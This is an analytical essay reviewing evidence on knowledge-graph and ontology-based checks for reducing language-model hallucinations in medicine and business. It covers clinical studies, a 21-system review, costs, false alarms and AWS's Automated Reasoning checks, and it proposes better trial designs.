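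Second-hand reports of *Ontology-grounded knowledge graphs for mitigating hallucinations in large language models* (Taha, Morsey and Ali, 2026) give a much larger effect. According to these reports, an assistant based on a knowledge graph reached 98% accuracy on clinical questions, against 37% for ChatGPT-4, and false statements fell from 63% to 1.7%. These may be the same result reported twice, with "false statements" simply meaning wrong answers, since the two figures add up to 100% for ChatGPT-4 and 99.7% for the assistant.

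Interpreting the gap requires knowing whether ChatGPT-4 had the same sources. The same researchers had earlier published *A Semantic Ontology for Modeling COVID-19 Data in Egyptian Hospitals* (2025). If their clinical questions also depended on local hospital data, a model without that data could not have answered them reliably.

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with multiple-choice medical questions. A public medical graph added almost nothing on questions about facts the models already knew. On invented facts, which no model could have learned, access to the graph raised one model's accuracy from 23.3%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 98.7%. In one test, putting the source passage in the prompt worked as well as the graph. A rise from 37% to 98% could therefore come entirely from the information,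 with no benefit from the graph form.

The same doubt applies to *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, which compared a model with and without a graph on 80 questions. The graph linked symptoms to medicines, doses, safety information and sources. The researchers could check 78 pairs of answers for unsupported claims. Eleven answers from the model alone contained at least one such claim, and none of the answers with the graph did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although zero in 78 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The model alone was given no sources. The system with the graph could also reply that it had too little evidence, which may account for part of the improvement.

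Scores are harder to use without a comparison. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about hospital records. On the harder questions, experts gave it an average of 4.25 out of 5 and found no safety violations. The records came from only ten patients, and the graph built from them had 5,973 nodes and 5,963 links. The difference of ten, one for each patient, suggests that each patient's record was a separate tree, like a set of nested folders. If so, ordinary nested records could have held the same information.

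Comparisons with doctors can be misleading too. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* tested a system on the management of acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The system scored 96.7%, compared with 82.3% for general surgeons, 78.7% for gastroenterologists and 71.0% for emergency physicians. The test measured agreement with a published guideline that was also the system's knowledge base. The result shows that the system can apply the guideline, but not that patients would do better.

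Recent models still need outside facts for some tasks. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude, on matching medical terms to SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a number. Without retrieval, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the numbers they produced did not exist. With retrieval, two of the models invented only one number each. A gate could reject the remaining invented numbers by looking them up, but it would pass a real number for the wrong disease.

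### A review of 21 clinical systems

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, reviewed 21 systems that combine language models with rules, ontologies or knowledge graphs. They sorted them by how much authority the symbolic component has, and compared each system's score with the baseline in its own study:

| Role of the symbolic component | Median improvement over the baseline |
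|---|---|
| Processes the model's output afterwards | 9% |
| Puts rules in the prompt or limits the options | 16% |
| Retrieves facts for the model | 26% |
| Checks the output and can reject it | 40% |

Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that systems improve more when the symbolic component can reject an answer. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Only 14 studies supplied figures, so each median comes from a handful of systems, which differ in task, model and baseline. The improvements also overlap widely, ranging from 5% to 61% for systems that can reject an answer and from 4% to 126% for those that retrieve facts.

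Relative improvement is also a poor scale for comparing systems. A system for diagnosing sleep disorders raised accuracy from 82.6% to 99.5%, which removed 97% of the errors but is a relative gain of only 20%. The baseline was GPT-3.5 and the system used a version of Llama 3, so the rules were not the only difference. A graph-based system for sorting patients' messages by urgency raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.88, a relative gain of 226%, which is well above the maximum of 126% given in the review's text.

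The message system misclassified one emergency among 1,020 messages, which the review reports as a rate of 0.1%. But the 1,020 appears to include all messages, not just emergencies. If only 20 of them had been emergencies, the system would have missed 5% of emergencies.

The review is also inconsistent about the quality of the studies. It rates all 21 at high risk of bias in the text, but six at high risk and 15 at low risk in the detailed table. Nine of the 21 studies tested their system on independent data. A separate review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, found 12 studies that used knowledge graphs to retrieve facts, guide reasoning or check answers, and also calls the approach promising.

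### Cost, upkeep and audit records

The studies in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review are more informative about running time and cost. Systems that check and reject answers took 2 to 88 seconds per query, and one cancer-records system cost 100 times as much as its baseline. Rules can also save money. A system that extracts information about statins from clinical notes first filtered the notes with 99 simple rules, which cut calls to GPT-4o by 70% without missing any relevant notes.

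Writing the rules can take a long time. The developers of Plato-3, an expert system used in nuclear medicine, spent 18 months encoding rules for cancer staging. Eight of the 21 studies reported that their symbolic component lagged behind current medical evidence. Seven reported that their system failed to match ordinary language to the right concept, and one of these systems could not interpret "liver gunk". In six, the symbolic component failed to catch false statements, including a claim that exercise causes sepsis.

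An ontology that experts maintain can also cause many false alarms. When Orzechowski and colleagues applied such an ontology to agents querying a company's knowledge graph, it flagged between 20.5% and 25.9% of the correct answers. Suppose an agent gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the check catches all the wrong ones. At the lower rate, staff would also have to review about 185 correct answers, so nearly two thirds of the alarms would be false.

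Rombach and colleagues argue that drug manufacturing can bear these costs because companies there already maintain procedures, controlled vocabularies and process models for regulators. Their design adds a knowledge graph of past quality problems, linked to batches, suppliers and corrective actions. For the graph to remain usable as an official record, the software would have to track which document each fact came from, whether that document is still in force and who may change the entry. The researchers have not reported a trial of the design.

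A system can keep good records and still make bad decisions. In one example, a language model must classify a manufacturing fault as minor, major or critical, and a rule requires the company to notify regulators of critical faults. If the model labels a critical fault as minor, the answer has the right format, no rule is triggered and the log shows a compliant process. An auditor could at least find the label later and see when the mistake occurred. Of the 21 clinical systems, 12 had some explicit audit mechanism.

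### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a symbolic check for text as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its set of safety tools for language models. The product, called Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into a list of variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a logic solver tests the translation against the rules. The product does not need a knowledge graph of facts about particular people or things.

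A hospital's policy might define the variables "allergic to penicillins" and "may take amoxicillin", with a rule that the first excludes the second. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, Ana, that she may take amoxicillin. If she has mentioned her allergy, the check finds the answer invalid. If she hasn't, the answer is consistent with the policy in some cases but doesn't follow from it, and AWS calls this verdict "satisfiable". Other verdicts cover text that the models translate in conflicting ways and text that is too complex to check. At launch, the product returned these findings without blocking the answer, so the customer's software had to handle unclear cases.

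AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for judging text against a written policy. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful answers the policy covers or how often the check gives a clear verdict. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 100 correct answers, and the check calls 20 valid and 80 unclear. Every clear verdict is right, but the hospital still has to decide what to do with the 80 unclear answers. It could send them all to a nurse, which would be safe but expensive, or let them through, which would make the check much less useful.

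### What vendors publish

Companies that sell knowledge graphs for business data tend to have evidence about accuracy, not safety. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), who worked at the data company data.world, reported that a knowledge graph raised the accuracy of question answering over a company database from 16% to 54%. A language model wrote queries for the graph, which described the data in business terms, instead of querying the database directly as it did in the baseline.

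This is a company statement, but it is better supported than most advertising because the team published a benchmark and compared two methods. The results suggest that describing the data helps a model find the right records, but the comparison had no content-matched control, and nearly half the answers were still wrong. Allemang and Sequeda next developed a check that uses the ontology to detect faulty queries, which is closer to a safeguard.

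The figures are also old. Orzechowski and colleagues tested seven newer models on a private graph in 2026, and five answered at least 92.9% of the questions correctly without an ontology in the prompt. The questions were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a vendor's gain from 2024 may be much smaller with a current model.

No hospital or vendor appears to have published counts of harmful incidents before and after adopting one of these safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched checks on and off in their medical-records trial, but they used simulated tasks. Gorenshtein and colleagues call for studies that follow systems in use and measure prevented errors and patient safety.

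Even comparing the number of reported incidents before and after a gate is introduced could mislead. A gate that logs every blocked order records mistakes that nobody recorded before, so reported incidents could rise while fewer patients come to harm. Reported incidents could also fall because the hospital switched to a better model in the same month. A hospital could avoid both problems by introducing the gate in a few randomly chosen wards at a time, keeping the same model everywhere, and having patients' records reviewed for harm by people who don't know which wards have the gate.
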